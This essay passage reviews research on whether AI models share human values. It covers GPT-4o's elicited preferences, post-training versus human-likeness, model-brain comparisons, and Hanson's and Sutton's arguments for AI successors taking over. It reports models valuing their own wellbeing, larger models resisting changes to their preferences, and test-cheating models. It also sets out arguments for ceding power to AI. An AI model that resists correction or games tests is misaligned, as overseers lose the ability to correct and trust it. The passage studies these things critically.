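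Some of the results look human. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, the value it gave the later sum fell with the length of the wait, along roughly the same kind of curve that psychologists find in people. Larger models also tended to avoid outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

The models also had preferences that no company would have chosen. The team calculated from GPT-4o's answers about different numbers of lives that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Humans often prefer themselves to strangers too, but they don't want to pass that trait on to a machine. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences.

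The researchers derived GPT-4o's exchange rate between lives from curves fitted to many one-letter answers, without ever offering it such a trade, and the model may deny having any such preference if asked directly. When questions allowed a free answer, the largest models named their top-ranked option a little over 60 percent of the time, so the rankings predict what a model says only moderately well. The study is good evidence that training leaves models with fairly consistent preferences that nobody selected, but weaker evidence about what they would do with real power.

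### How post-training pulls away

If pre-training carries human culture over, a base model ought to resemble people more closely than the assistant made from it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They used Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments written out as transcripts, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, people see a word such as "seaplane" and press one key if it exists in English and another if it doesn't.

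Each model read a transcript and predicted the person's next response. A model scored well if it gave a high probability to what the person actually did, including the mistakes. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

Such gaps are small by the usual conventions, but they are growing. In successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following rose from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models became better at predicting people. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues think one reason is that base models learn to imitate people's shortcuts and errors, which post-training then replaces with correct answers.

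Psych-201 measures how closely a model predicts human behaviour. A poor score could mean that training removed a human bias or that it removed something we would want to keep, so a model that makes fewer human mistakes is not necessarily less kind. The result does show that being helpful and being human-like are different targets, and that companies aim for helpfulness.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training a model to give the answers people prefer doesn't by itself make it behave more like a person, and can make it behave less like one. Models trained this way gave longer and less varied answers than people did. Training models directly on what people wrote made their answers harder to tell from human ones.

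Post-training doesn't have to make a model behave less like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments. It predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, even on new tasks. But few customers want an assistant that reproduces their errors, so companies have little reason to sell one.

### Comparisons with the brain

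Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with recordings from people's brains. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using recordings from people learning a small artificial language. For seven days, 102 adults judged whether sentences were grammatical and were told after each one whether they were right. fMRI recorded their brain activity on the first day.

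Meanwhile, the team trained tiny networks on the same language, using the same design but different goals. One predicted the next word, another learned from corrections to its grammar judgements, and a third learned from rewards. For each network, the team checked whether sentences that produced similar activity in the network also produced similar activity in the brain.

The word-predicting network matched the brain patterns best, although the people were learning from corrections. The network that learned from corrections better predicted which individuals would do well on the last day, and the network that learned from rewards explained nothing significant. This fits the idea that text prediction is the more human-like part of a language model's training. But the networks had only two hidden layers and learned a toy language, so the study provides little evidence about large models and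 none about values.

Studies of larger models find a real but narrow resemblance to the brain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research that compared 34 snapshots of models during training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models' match with brain activity peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, within the first 3 percent of training, and then levelled off or fell. The match followed the models' grasp of grammar rather than their ability to use language in the world. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) likewise links a difference between the brain's two halves to grammatical skill.

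Other findings give more support to the idea that language models resemble the brain. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the match improves with model size, and *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites earlier work in which training to follow instructions also improved it. That last result seems to conflict with what Binz and colleagues found, but they measured people's choices, and a model could process sentences more like a person while making less humanlike decisions. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* cites a warning that a high correlation between models and brains doesn't prove that they work on the same principles.

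For the question of values, the main problem is that the match between models and the brain is in the language regions. According to research cited in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, these regions are not active when people do arithmetic or work out what somebody else is thinking. They are also far from the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places our inborn drives. A model could imitate the language regions perfectly and have nothing that corresponds to the drives.

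### Hanson and Sutton on our descendants

Hanson took up Moravec's phrase in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). Future human-level AIs, he writes, are not competing aliens but "literally our descendants". He argues as follows:

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for the behaviour of you and your descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
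3. We are giving AIs the tendency to express and value things from our culture, such as laughter, love, friendship, law and liberty.
4. AIs will tend to give the same things to the AIs that they help to build.

He concludes that fighting AIs because they seem strange would be an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even those very different from oneself. He compares fighting them to keeping everyone on Earth for fear that space settlers will one day outnumber those who stay.

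People don't have to want what natural selection favours, though, and a parent can love a child and still object to being killed by one. Someone happy to let people settle in space may also care a great deal about who goes first. The argument depends most on its third step, which claims both that language models express love and friendship and that they value them. The models plainly express them, because they learned from people who wrote about them, but Yudkowsky and Soares dispute whether the models value them. The experiments with bad advice show how quickly the expression can change.

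Hanson also thought AIs would turn on people only after a sudden and radical change, because their makers test and monitor them so closely. Monitoring does help, but a company can only correct the problems its tests find, and the cheating models had perfect scores. He expected AIs to need decades before they could replace people in most job tasks, which would have left plenty of time to correct them, but that forecast looks much less secure now.

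Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is equally welcoming of AI successors, but he expects them to inherit less from humans. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that language models are "about mimicking people" and have no real goals, and he expects machines that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Hanson would call a machine our descendant because it contains human culture, whereas Sutton regards dependence on human knowledge as a limitation that better machines will outgrow.

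He argues that people will hand over to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

In his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in another talk that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. In an interview, he says that people can choose to be horrified by such machines or to say "they are our offspring and we should be proud of them".

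Patel accepts all four steps but doesn't find kinship reassuring. He says that Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about giving power to a future generation of them. Sutton answers that most people already have little control over the world, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world's present state is "pretty bad". Patel replies that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that he would want to know what kind of change to expect. He compares AI to children whose parents don't plan their careers but do teach them to be honest and refuse to do harm.

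Sutton asks whether there are values that everyone could agree on. He accepts that we might teach AIs general principles, as we do with children, but he expects the children to end up with values that seem strange to their parents. He also says that people should be able to choose change and not have it imposed on them.

Earlier in the interview, Sutton is much less relaxed about values that change. He imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn new things and then reads their knowledge back into its own mind. He warns that this knowledge could contain "hidden goals" that warp the AI or destroy it. Sutton thinks a digital mind should guard against this, and people about to hand over their world have the same reason to ask what goals their successors will have.
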